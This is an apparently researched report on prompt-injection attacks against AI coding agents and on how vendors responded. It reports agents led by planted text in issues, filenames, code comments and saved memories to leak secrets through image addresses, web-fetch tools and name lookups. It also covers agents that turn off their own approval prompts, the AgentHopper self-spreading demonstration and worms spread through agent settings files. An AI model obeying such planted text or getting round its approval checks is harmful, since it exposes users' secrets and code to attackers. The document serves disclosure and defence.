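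Jules had a planner and worker agents. The workers could run terminal commands, but they normally started only after the user approved the plan or the approval timer ran out. The planner could read files and open web pages without that approval. In a demonstration from Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, a GitHub issue led the planner to send out an entire source file through its web-page tool before it had proposed a plan. Rehberger advised users to read Jules's plans carefully, but that can't prevent an attack the planner carries out before proposing one.

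He suggested that Google have Jules list every outside address in the plan and connect to no others, so that the user would approve the addresses before Jules connected to them. But a planner may need to read a web page to work out the plan, and the user would have to approve that page separately.

Windsurf also had a tool that let the agent read web pages without approval. Fetching a page sends its address to a server, and the model can put a secret in that address, so even a tool that only fetches text can leak data. Amazon Q's developers made a similar mistake when they classed network programs as read-only.

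Other researchers found the same weakness in Windsurf. In Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, part of the planted text was in a file's name, which Windsurf added to the user's request. The agent then sent details of the project to an outside site. Windsurf pointed out that the editor turns off its AI features if the user does not trust a folder. Tenable replied that this stops the assistant from doing its job, and proposed an approval prompt for the web-page tool. Tenable knew of no fix when it published in October 2025.

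Google's Antigravity editor, released the following month, is based on Windsurf's code. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity leaked data through both images and the web-page tool.

### Why turning off auto-approval is not enough

To steal data, an attacker needs the agent to collect it and then send it out. Turning off auto-approval mainly affects the first step. Cline, for example, read the project's secrets file without asking and then displayed an image whose address contained the secret. If Cline needs approval to read files, planted text can no longer make it open the secrets file silently, and a developer who asked it to explain one file may wonder why it is asking to read another.

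However, the chat window still loads the image, so the attacker can take whatever is already in the conversation. This may include the code the user asked about, an error message containing a password, or a private ticket that the agent fetched for a legitimate reason. Embrace the Red therefore recommends turning auto-approval off by default to limit the damage, but treats the image display as the flaw to fix.

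In Windsurf, the equivalent setting did not even limit the agent's collection of secrets. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a test in which text planted in a project's introductory file led the agent to find a key in the secrets file and send it to an outside address. The attack worked with "Auto Execution" off, probably because the setting applied to terminal commands, while the agent used its own tools to read files and web pages.

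It is unclear whether Cline has fixed its image flaw. Rehberger's post describes the flaw as unaddressed, and he withheld the core of his planted text for that reason. The closest later evidence is *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) by Mindgard, a security firm that had reported four other flaws in Cline, including a leak through a name lookup. Those four flaws appeared to be fixed when Mindgard tested version 3.35.0 on 31 October 2025.

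Mindgard did not test image loading. When it repeated the lookup attack, the model identified the planted text and did not follow it, but that does not show that Cline had changed its rules for running commands. Mindgard warned that variations of its attacks might still work. A newer model may also refuse the image attack, but the image would still load if an attacker found wording that the model followed. Cline's users have good reason to assume that images can still leak secrets.

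### ChatGPT and deep research agents

The series also covered leaks from products that are not coding agents. Since December 2023, ChatGPT had checked whether an image's address was "safe" before loading it, a design that Willison (2023) called half-baked because it did not simply block outside images. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that the check accepted addresses under windows.net. Microsoft owns the domain, but its customers can open storage accounts there and read the logs, just as they can rent machines under azure.com, which Codex permitted. ChatGPT's system prompt contained recent conversations, so a malicious PDF could expose unrelated chats. Another post reported exfiltration from deep research agents, which read many untrusted pages by design and so complete the trifecta if they also have private data and a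 way to send it out. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Tenable had found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT that could expose memories and chat histories, and that OpenAI had addressed some of them.

### An instruction saved to memory

Rehberger's attack on Cursor read the agent's stored memories, and his attack on Windsurf added a new one. Coding agents save facts as memories, such as which testing tool a developer prefers, and the software supplies them to the model in later conversations. Windsurf's system prompt included a tool for creating memories, and according to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the model could use it without approval.

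Rehberger planted an instruction in a comment in a C program. When the developer asked Windsurf to analyse the file, the agent saved the instruction as a memory. The only sign was a small notice in the corner of the window. In later conversations, the model received the instruction along with the developer's genuine preferences, and it added an image to its replies with details of the conversation in the image's address. The image could be transparent and one pixel in size, so the developer would see nothing unusual. The log on Rehberger's server showed that the details had arrived.

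In the other leaks, the attacker can only take data from the conversation in which the model reads the planted text. Once Windsurf has saved the instruction to memory, the attack continues even if the developer closes or deletes the file. The attacker can also get information that did not exist when the developer opened the file, such as a password typed a week later. Being careful with unfamiliar projects doesn't help in a later session, because the text now comes from the agent's own memory.

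Rehberger calls this technique SpAIware and first demonstrated it against ChatGPT in 2024, where it sent him everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered. He had earlier reported that planted text could create false memories, but OpenAI classed that as a model safety issue and closed the report, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI issued a fix after he combined the false memory with a way to send the user's data out.

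If Windsurf stopped loading images and restricted its web-page tool, a planted memory could no longer send conversations out by those routes. It could still do damage because, as Rehberger notes, an attacker could have the agent add a backdoor to the code it writes or give the developer false information. The harm would then spread beyond the editor when the developer released the code.

He proposes that the agent suggest a memory and let the user decide whether to save it, as Devin and Manus did. These prompts should be rare, and a memory is usually short enough to read, but the fix works only if the prompt shows the full text.

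Until then, Rehberger advised users to inspect their stored memories regularly. That takes several clicks in Windsurf's settings, and users have to know the list exists. Even he sometimes didn't notice right away when the agent added a memory in ordinary use.

He later found the same combination in Microsoft's 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot. According to a daily.dev summary of his talk, one successful attack could expose emails and passwords from any later conversation. Microsoft fixed the flaws in early 2026.

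### Comparing the repairs

The most complete fix for leaks through images is to stop loading images from other websites. VS Code's chat stopped supporting remote images in version 1.100.1, according to Microsoft's advisory GHSA-742r-ggwg-vqxm. Developers lose little, because programming questions rarely require remote images.

Microsoft had previously relied on VS Code's list of trusted domains, which the editor also uses to determine whether to warn people before opening a link. It stopped using the list for chat because chat raises more security concerns than opening an address in a browser. A person who opens a link to a trusted site usually knows why, but in a chat the model writes the address and may add private data to it. Rehberger still recommended the list to the makers of Windsurf and Cline, though Microsoft had already stopped using it for chat.

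A separate list of allowed image domains can work better if the vendor keeps it short. GitHub fixed Copilot Chat in 2024 by refusing images from untrusted domains. Products that run in a browser can enforce such a list with a Content Security Policy, which limits the sites a page can load material from. The policy applies however the model writes the request, including through a diagram.

The list of permitted sites fails if an attacker can receive data at one of them. Willison describes two cases. Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce assistant still permitted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data. Antigravity's browser tool by default permitted webhook.site, a service that gives anyone an address and shows them the requests sent to it. Vendors therefore have to check who can use each site on the list, and keep checking as ownership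 changes.

In 2023, Anthropic fixed a data exfiltration vulnerability in its Claude chat service by requiring the user to click "Show Image" before the window fetched a picture. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* calls this imperfect but says it prevents automatic leaks. Some other vendors show the full address before the product contacts another site. The user then has to recognise private data in a long string of characters, and many harmless addresses contain such strings too. Still, the user loses nothing by refusing an unexpected picture, whereas refusing a command may stop the agent's work.

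Unlike blocking images, the confirmation can also cover ordinary links. A link's address can carry the same data, but the data leaves only when someone clicks. Rehberger advised Windsurf not to display links to untrusted sites and never to open a link automatically.

These changes are small, and Rehberger describes the image flaw as quite easy to fix. Amp and Cursor fixed it without giving up any function that developers depend on. The image leaks in OpenHands, Cline and Windsurf therefore need a different explanation from the one Willison gives for the unfixed flaws in the series, which is that fixing them would make the tools much less useful.

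A tool that reads web pages is harder to restrict, because developers want the agent to look up documentation on sites they have not listed in advance. Anthropic tried a different limit in the web-fetch tool it offered developers in September 2025. The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in a user's message or a search result. This prevents the usual theft, in which the model puts a secret into a new address. Willison points out that many applications paste strangers' text into the user message the model receives, and the tool accepts addresses in that text. The rule also applies only to the fetch tool, so it does not restrict an agent that can run network commands without approval.

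## AgentHopper, a demonstration of spread between agents

In most of the series, planted text harmed only the developer whose agent read it. AgentHopper, the program in the last post, showed that the harm could spread to other developers. Embrace the Red calls it an "AI virus" and describes it moving between code repositories through the coding agents of the people who work on them.

The demonstration worked because the agents in GitHub Copilot, Amp and AWS Kiro could change their own settings, and Amazon Q Developer could run `find` without asking. Rehberger wrote a single text that worked against all four. When a developer's agent read it, the agent started AgentHopper, which copied the text into the developer's other repositories and sent the changes to GitHub. If a colleague then downloaded one of those repositories and used a vulnerable agent in it, the colleague's repositories became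 infected too, even if the two developers used different products.

The language model only followed the planted text far enough to start a program, and that program, which was ordinary software, did the copying. Rehberger compared it to viruses he remembered from the Commodore Amiga, a 1980s home computer. Those viruses stayed in memory and infected the next floppy disk inserted.

He had the idea during a few weeks when the flaws in these products were all unpatched. By his account, the vendors had patched all of them before he published AgentHopper, though AWS's first fix for Kiro covered only Supervised mode. He also built in a safety switch that required his approval before the program touched each repository, so that it could not spread by accident.

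Rehberger found it "seemingly quite easy" to produce such a program by describing it to an AI model. Finding the four flaws, which he had already done, was harder. His test proves that an infection can cross from one product to another, but because he ran it in his own environment, it doesn't show how far one would spread among strangers who use different versions or settings, or no agent at all.

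### The conditions for spread

To spread, AgentHopper needed an agent that runs commands without approval, permission to push code (upload it to a shared repository), and other developers who open that repository with a vulnerable agent. An infection dies out unless each infected developer passes it on to at least one other, on average. A fix can therefore stop the spread without reaching every developer.

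The vendors' patches stopped the agents from running commands without approval. This also protected the developers who would have been infected next, since the attack could spread to them only if their own agents were vulnerable. But the patches protect only people who install them, and Rehberger warned that users can recreate the danger by allowlisting risky commands or auto-approving everything. A team gains little protection from using several products if the same injected text works on all of them.

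Running the agent in a sandbox does not stop the unapproved command from running, but it keeps the command away from the developer's keys and other repositories. The infection may still get into the project the agent is working on if the agent can push to it.

Rehberger's advice to developers is mostly about controlling permission to push code. He recommended passphrases for SSH keys, the files that log developers in to services such as GitHub, and for the keys they use to sign their changes. A program that finds a protected key cannot use it unless someone has unlocked it. He also recommended branch protection, GitHub rules that can require a colleague's review before a change enters the main version of the code. A reviewer would probably notice AgentHopper's text, which it put at the top of a source file.

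Both measures leave gaps. A passphrase on an SSH key does not protect access tokens, a separate kind of credential that many developer tools store. Branch protection covers only the branches (parallel versions of the code) that the project's owners have chosen to protect.

Rehberger also hoped that GitHub and the makers of security software would watch for widespread infections. Detection can keep the last condition from being met, because GitHub can remove the infected repositories before more developers open them.

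### The Nx packages

Attackers were already using coding agents while the series was running. On 26 August 2025, someone published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner says in *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident, that the packages were available for four hours. Kurmi (2025), of the security firm StepSecurity, says they were available for just over five, and calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search a victim's machine and steal data.

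No language model was involved in the break-in. Nx had an automated job that checked pull request titles, and a programming mistake allowed commands in a title to run. The attacker exploited this to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code.

When a developer installed one of the altered packages, a script collected passwords and tokens and looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then published what it had collected in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

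Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked, using the security firm's data from over a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Overall, the agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets.

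The parts of the malware that used no AI did much more damage. They published secrets from more than 1,700 users, including at least a GitHub token from each. Someone then used stolen tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

Like AgentHopper, the Nx malware used coding agents that ran without approval, along with the victim's GitHub access. But the Nx malware was already running when it started the agent, whereas in AgentHopper planted text made an agent start the program. The model received the Nx request as if it came from the user, so this was not prompt injection, and the patches that stop an agent from editing its settings would not have helped.

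The Nx malware also did not spread by itself. It stole secrets from victims' machines but did not add itself to their code. The theft could have led to further attacks by hand, since Wiz found that almost 100 of the stolen npm tokens still worked after the first burst of activity. In response, Nx stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and began requiring a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

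### Clinejection

The attack on Cline's release process started with text aimed at the Claude Code agent that had sorted the project's new issues since December 2025. Each issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. Khan tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository, and *Clinejection* reports that the agent followed the instructions in a planted title in every attempt.

The agent's job could not publish anything, but it shared a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker could steal that job's publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

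Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and, after several attempts to reach the company, published his findings on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) writes on Cline's behalf that the team removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February an unknown person used the token that should have been deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

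That version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program, and otherwise matched the previous release. It was available for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extension, which has far more users.

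The intruder probably used an issue title. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder used it. Cline's post-mortem attributes the theft to the same flaw but does not identify the issue the intruder opened.

If that explanation is right, Clinejection comes closer to AgentHopper than the Nx attack does. Planted text took over an agent that could run commands without approval, and the result reached other developers through software they trusted. But the agent ran in an automated job instead of on someone's computer, and it had no permission to push code. Limiting that permission is one of the defences against AgentHopper, but it did not help here because the attacker could reach the publishing credentials by another route.

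The infection also stopped after one step, because the altered release contained neither planted text nor a self-copying program. It affected developers who installed it whether or not they used a coding agent. Cline has since removed the issue-sorting job, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and be unable to run commands.

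### A worm that used agents' settings files

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In June 2026, one called Miasma spread through files that coding agents load when they start. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that the group TeamPCP had released publicly in May. OpenSourceMalware reports that Mini Shai-Hulud already placed start-up files for Claude Code and VS Code in up to fifty branches of every repository it could reach.

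Miasma stole a developer's GitHub token and used it to add files to other repositories. The files caused Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code to run the worm when a developer opened the project. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reported that the same commit was added to five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds. A search of GitHub found 123 repositories with the worm's start-up files, and the true number is probably higher because the search covered only part of the site.

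One of the affected projects belonged to Microsoft. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that the company shut down more than 70 of its own repositories while it investigated, though some of them may not have contained the worm. Microsoft later restored the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected files, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*.

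Miasma spread by the route AgentHopper had demonstrated ten months earlier, from a developer's machine to a repository and from there to the next developer's agent. But it seldom had to trick a model. Claude Code's settings file can contain hooks, which are commands that the software runs at certain moments, such as the start of a session. The model doesn't decide whether a hook runs, so its resistance to prompt injection is irrelevant. Patches meant to stop agents from editing their own settings don't help either, because the altered file comes with the project.

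Cursor was the exception. The worm gave it a project rule, a text file of standing instructions, that told the agent to run the malicious program. SafeDep classes this as prompt injection. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, found that a later version of the worm also tried to influence the models in Windsurf, Copilot and Aider this way. Neither analysis shows how many infections came through such text. Miasma is therefore a documented case of self-spreading malware that used coding agents, partly through planted text, but there is no evidence that it needed the text to spread.

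Fogel recommends that agents ask for an explicit decision before they run any hook or task that came with a project. VS Code's restricted mode is weaker protection than it seems, because developers routinely trust a colleague's project and a stolen token lets the worm write to it under the colleague's name. Automated build systems often turn off approval prompts. Fogel also wants agents to ask before pushing to other repositories, but this would not have stopped AgentHopper or Miasma, because both used a separate program to push.

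The version of the worm that Fogel analysed could delete the user's files if the stolen token was revoked to stop it from pushing code. He advises isolating the machine and removing the worm's monitoring program before revoking the token.

### Text that copies itself

Ordinary software did the copying in both AgentHopper and Miasma, but in several experiments in 2026 the model itself passed on the planted text. Researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, tested this with simulated teams and chains of agents, each in its own sandbox. The agents kept some files between sessions, and the contents of those files became part of their system prompts. In one test, the researchers passed four sets of harmful instructions through a chain of 20 agents, and all four reached the last agent.

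Agents with a queue of real coding tasks spread the instructions less often. A one-paragraph warning in the system prompt nearly stopped the spread. The researchers then tried more than 150 variants against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none infected more than one agent in the chain.

OpenAI disclosed related findings on 25 September 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the company's automated system for finding attacks found text that agents copied into their own emails and files. This happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effect outside them.

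The researcher Håkon Måløy showed the same behaviour in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes hidden instructions that Copilot copies into a new document when someone uses an infected one as a source. This requires no unapproved commands or permission to push code, because the user asked Copilot to write the document. Måløy published after 144 days without a working fix but withheld the text of the instructions. His worm was also a demonstration, and no published account appears to document planted text spreading from model to model outside such tests.

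Attackers have, however, used planted text to try to infect a single machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) reported that the firm Forever Security had found a malicious instruction file for OpenAI's Codex on a customer's computer. The firm's software stopped the attack there, but nobody knew how the file had reached the customer. Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, also ran its own tests, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. Codex changed its settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. The changed settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, in any project. The report does not describe the file copying itself to other machines.

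## What each vendor did with the reports

Rehberger waited to publish AgentHopper until the vendors had patched the four flaws it used. Microsoft, Sourcegraph and Amazon patched them within about six weeks of his reports. Other companies had not fixed their flaws by the time he published, three to five months after he reported them. In his announcement on Embrace the Red, he wrote that some vendors had ignored his reports for months and that a few had stopped replying.

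The table covers the twelve coding agents in the series, and all its dates are in 2025. For a flaw that was still open when Rehberger published, the "Days" column counts from his report to his post. A dash in that column means there are no exact dates to count between, and a dash under "CVE" means no CVE number is known.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days | CVE | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
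| Claude Code: name lookups | 26 May | 6 June | 11 | CVE-2025-55284 | CVE record, 16 August |
| Amazon Q Developer: running commands | 4 July | 17 July | 13 | Refused | AWS bulletin, 7 October |
| AWS Kiro: settings files | 15 July | 1 August | 17 | None | AWS bulletin, 7 October |
| Amazon Q Developer: name lookups | 5 July | 29 July | 24 | None | AWS bulletin, 7 October |
| Cursor: images in diagrams | 30 June | 29 July | 29 | CVE-2025-54132 | CVE record, 1 August |
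| GitHub Copilot: settings file | 29 June | 12 August | 44 | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE record, 12 August |
| Amp: images; hidden text | 14 June | Soon afterwards | – | – | Blog posts, 16 and 17 August |
| Amp: settings file | Early July | Within a few days | – | – | Blog post, 5 August |
| Jules: hidden text | 26 May | Open | 81 | – | Blog post, 15 August |
| Jules: images; web-page tool | 21 May | Open | 84 | – | Blog post, 13 August |
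| Cline: images | 29 May | Open | 90 | – | Blog post, 27 August |
| Devin: remote control | 6 April | Open | 122 | – | Blog post, 6 August |
| OpenHands: images; running commands | 13 March | Open | 149 | – | Blog posts, 9 and 10 August; company article, 14 August |
| Windsurf: images; web-page tool | Before August | Open | – | – | Blog posts from 21 August |
| Codex: domain list | Before August | Closed without a change | – | – | Blog post, 2 August |

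### Fixes within weeks

Of the repairs with exact dates, Anthropic's was the fastest. It rated the Claude Code report as high severity soon after receiving it, and told Rehberger 11 days later that it had fixed the flaw. The flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, as republished by GCVE (2025), is dated 16 August, 71 days after the fix and five days after Rehberger's post. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users were safe without a warning, but anyone who had turned updates off could not have found the flaw in the catalogue until then.

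Microsoft fixed the flaw 44 days after Rehberger reported it, but may have known about it before his report. According to Embrace The Red, the company confirmed that his demonstration worked and asked him some questions. A few weeks later, its security team told him that it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 July and released the fix in its monthly security updates on 12 August, the day Rehberger published.

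Microsoft's CVE record omits VS Code, the program in which Rehberger demonstrated the flaw. The record's title names GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, but GCVE lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, in releases before 17.14.12. Visual Studio and VS Code are separate programs despite their similar names. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with lists of affected products, and a scanner relying on this record would not have flagged VS Code. Microsoft revised the record in February 2026 without adding VS Code. Possibly both products had the flaw and Microsoft filed the entry under only one.

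In its brief description, Microsoft calls the flaw "command injection" and mentions neither the settings file nor planted text. An administrator would have to follow the link to Rehberger's post to learn that the agent had turned off its own approval prompts.

Cursor's developers fixed the flaw on 7 July, a week after the report, but did not release the fix until 29 July. The CVE record appeared on 1 August and Rehberger's post on 4 August. Of all the vendors, Cursor came closest to the intended order of coordinated disclosure, in which the fix comes first, then the notice to users, then the details. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger also received official credit for the finding.

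A second CVE record, for the gaps in that fix, followed on 3 October, so the 29 days in the table measure only the time to Cursor's first fix. One sentence of the description in GCVE's copy of the record matches Rehberger's August post word for word.

Sourcegraph fixed all three Amp flaws that Rehberger reported. He wrote about two of them on 14 June and the third in early July. Sourcegraph fixed the third "within a few days", according to Embrace The Red. The company did not wait for the model makers to solve the hidden-text problem, which Rehberger had reported to most of them more than 16 months earlier.

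The severity scores are not very useful for comparing these vendors. Claude Code's flaw scored much higher than Cursor's, even though a comment in a source file could make either agent leak an API key.

### Amazon's fixes and the refused CVE

AWS fixed all the flaws in Amazon Q Developer and Kiro within 24 days, at least in the modes its fixes covered, but it disagreed with Rehberger about what to tell customers. After fixing the `find` flaw in July, Amazon asked him to hold back his post for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE and they could publish together. According to Embrace the Red, AWS told him the day before the post appeared that it would not assign a CVE after all, because the attack "first requires system compromise".

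Rehberger replied in the post that he did not understand what AWS meant. He found it alarming that customers would not hear about a flaw with such severe effects. He also pointed out that Microsoft had just issued a CVE for a Copilot flaw with the same result.

The demonstrated attack did not require a compromised system, which is one that an attacker already controls. The attacker controlled only a comment in a source file. The developer had the file on the computer and asked Amazon Q to explain it, and neither of those gives a stranger control of the machine. If the attack did require a compromised system, the flaw would matter very little, because someone who can already run commands on a computer gains nothing from an agent that runs them.

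AWS explained its view more fully in its 7 October bulletin, published 82 days after the fix and about seven weeks after Rehberger's post. AWS says that exploiting the `find` flaw requires an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". The demonstration met both conditions, but a developer who asks about a file intends only to read it and usually can't know that it is malicious.

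The bulletin's account of the name-lookup leak is harder to defend. AWS writes that the developer has to "accept a prompt-injected suggestion", but adds in the same sentence that the commands could send data out without confirmation. In the demonstration described on Embrace the Red, Amazon Q ran `ping` without asking, so the developer had nothing to accept. AWS also calls the exposed data "metadata", but Rehberger received the first line of a secrets file, which contained a key.

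For Kiro, AWS states that the attacker needs "local system access" to plant the instructions. Rehberger again put them in a source file comment, and Embrace the Red adds that they could also arrive in an uploaded image or data returned by a tool.

The word "local" may come from the standard formula for scoring vulnerabilities, which can count an attack as local because the harmful content takes effect on the victim's own machine, even if the attacker is far away. Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw as local, requiring no privileges and some user action, but still rated its severity as high and issued a CVE. Anthropic's record for Claude Code lists a similar condition, that an attacker must be able to get untrusted text into the agent's context. Other vendors therefore issued CVEs despite the conditions AWS cited.

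A cautious developer might ask for an explanation of a file before running anything. Amazon Q was also supposed to ask before running dangerous commands, and AWS treated the missing prompts as something to fix. Both points weaken a better argument available to AWS, which is that the agent adds little danger because building or testing a stranger's project can run the stranger's code without any AI, so the developer's decision to trust the project is what protects the computer.

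Rehberger took the speed of Amazon's repairs as a sign of how severe the flaws were, but the repairs may have been quick because they were easy. Moving `find` from one list to another is a small change. His comparison with Copilot is stronger evidence. The Claude Code flaw is an even closer match for Amazon Q's name-lookup leak, because both products approved network programs such as `ping` in advance.

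AWS's October bulletin addressed some of Rehberger's complaints. In August he had written that AWS seemed reluctant to issue advisories for such products or to credit researchers publicly. The bulletin listed the fixed versions and thanked Embrace the Red, HiddenLayer and a researcher called MaccariTA. It also reminded customers that they share responsibility for security and should choose controls that suit their environment. Customers could hardly have done that for these flaws before Rehberger's posts appeared, because AWS had fixed them quietly.

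AWS has since issued CVEs for similar flaws. In March 2026, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) assigned one to a flaw that took effect when a user opened a malicious project folder, and advised people who could not update to avoid untrusted folders. AWS issued this CVE even though its argument about the developer's choice of project would apply best in this situation.

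AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (June 2026) concerns planted instructions that led Kiro to write to files that can start programs, such as VS Code's task file. Rehberger had reported nearly the same weakness in Kiro eleven months earlier. AWS describes the possible attackers as "remote unauthenticated actors", so it no longer treated local access as a requirement for this kind of attack.

In 2026, AWS announced two vulnerabilities in Amazon Q Developer in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, which credits Wiz. According to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*, one flaw meant that a settings file in a downloaded project could expose a developer's AWS credentials. Amazon then required the user's approval before any MCP server starts and limited which environment variables these servers can read. The other flaw, a failure to check symbolic links, let an attacker write files anywhere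 on the machine.

AWS may not be applying the new practice consistently. In July 2026, Fishbein (2026), working with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, reported that hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its MCP settings file and run an attacker's code. AWS patched this flaw without a CVE, according to *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config*, a summary of press coverage by the security vendor GajShield, though AWS could have issued one later.

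### Dates and versions that disagree

AWS states that it fixed the Kiro flaws in version 0.1.42, released on 1 August, while Rehberger writes that AWS had addressed them "by August 5". He may have learned of the release a few days after it came out. The repair took 17 days by AWS's date and at most 21 by his.

The bulletin wrongly lists Kiro's repaired version as the affected one, which matters more to users. AWS probably left out the "less than" sign it used for Amazon Q. Someone who read the entry literally would conclude that the repaired version was vulnerable and might think an older one was safe.

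Rehberger writes that Amazon fixed the `find` flaw in version 1.85 of the Amazon Q extension on 17 July. Press reports about another incident contradict the version number. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates version 1.84.0 to 17 July, and TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* dates version 1.85.0 to 24 July.

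AWS also gives 17 July, so the date is probably right and the extension number is probably wrong. AWS identifies the fix by the version of the language server, which is numbered separately from the extension, and notes that restarting the plugin updates the server. Users may therefore have received the fix without installing a new version of the extension.

In the other incident, someone who claimed to have obtained administrator credentials for the extension's public code planted a prompt telling the agent to delete data. Anyone who installed version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, got this prompt, whether or not they also got the fix for `find`. The intruder reportedly meant it as a warning about Amazon's security. Amazon acknowledged the incident on 23 July, removed the prompt in version 1.85.0 and said that no customer resources had been affected.

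The dates also conflict with Rehberger's recollection that the four flaws behind AgentHopper were all unpatched for a few weeks. Amazon released Kiro on 15 July and fixed the `find` flaw on 17 July, and Sourcegraph had probably fixed Amp by then. All four could therefore have been unpatched in public releases at the same time for two days at most. He may have been thinking of the longer period when several of them were unpatched.

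### Reports that went unanswered

Cline did the least with Rehberger's reports. Rehberger submitted the image flaw and other security problems on 29 May through the private reporting form on the project's GitHub page, but nobody appeared to be reading reports sent there. After 35 days he opened a public ticket to point this out. According to Embrace the Red, someone closed the ticket the same day, but nobody from the project discussed a fix with him. He published on the 90th day. Khan had similar trouble reaching Cline the following January.

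Rehberger suggested that Cline assign someone to security work. This would probably have helped more than any single fix, because a project can't repair reported flaws if nobody there reads the reports.

All-Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, had the longest notice. Rehberger reported two flaws on 13 March and wrote again a week later, but got no response. He then opened a public ticket, and someone promised to look at the reports. He had hoped to present the token leak and its fix in a keynote on 31 March, but left the leak out because there was no fix. He asked again in June, and in July he told the company he would publish in August. According to Embrace The Red, he received a reply on 9 August, the day he published and a day after he sent a separate email.

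Five days later the company explained its position in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025). Brennan accepts that an agent is vulnerable if it can read untrusted material and also send data out or do damage. He writes that a single common download tool is enough to give it both abilities.

The article describes a few tests with Claude Sonnet 4. OpenHands refused to run a script from a suspicious-sounding web address, and in another test it refused to send out a GitHub token. When the testers used a more innocent-sounding address, the agent examined the script but did not run it. Brennan calls the model's caution a "soft block" and concedes that other wording might get past it, as Rehberger's demonstrations already had. Brennan also notes that the agent may behave worse with models other than Claude.

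Brennan sees approval prompts as a stopgap. He argues that they defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work alone, and that engineers will agree without reading or choose not to be asked again. Rehberger shares the worry about engineers but still wanted OpenHands to ask before it ran commands. The company's command-line product did this by default, and Brennan promised to offer it as an option in the web version.

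Brennan also describes using a second model to check the agent's actions, but this can double the price and slow down every step. Customers who host OpenHands themselves can restrict its network access, although he expects small companies won't have the staff to write the rules. He also planned lists of permitted and forbidden domains, detection of planted text, and a log of each agent's actions. These resemble recommendations in Embrace the Red's post of 10 August, though Brennan doesn't mention Rehberger.

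The article does not discuss the image leak, which needed the simplest repair and which most of its defences would not stop.

Brennan also wrote that the company had not yet seen a real attack. An attacker would have to persuade a user to point OpenHands at a malicious source, which he considered about as easy as persuading someone to install an unknown software package. The comparison fits a developer who downloads a stranger's project, but it is less convincing for a GitHub issue on the developer's own project, because a stranger can write the issue and the developer has a good reason to ask the agent about it.

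Cognition acknowledged the Devin report within a few days in April. Rehberger then asked about fixes and a joint publication date, and Embrace The Red reports that those messages were still unanswered after more than 120 days. Cognition later added security profiles and approval settings that cover much of what he recommended, but it has not linked them to his report.

Rehberger reported his findings on Jules to Google in May, and in August Google asked to see his posts before publication. He sent them about a week ahead and heard nothing about the repairs before they went up. He published the posts on data leaks and hidden text 84 and 81 days after his reports, slightly less than the customary 90. Google could fairly have asked him to wait the remaining days, though he does not mention any such request.

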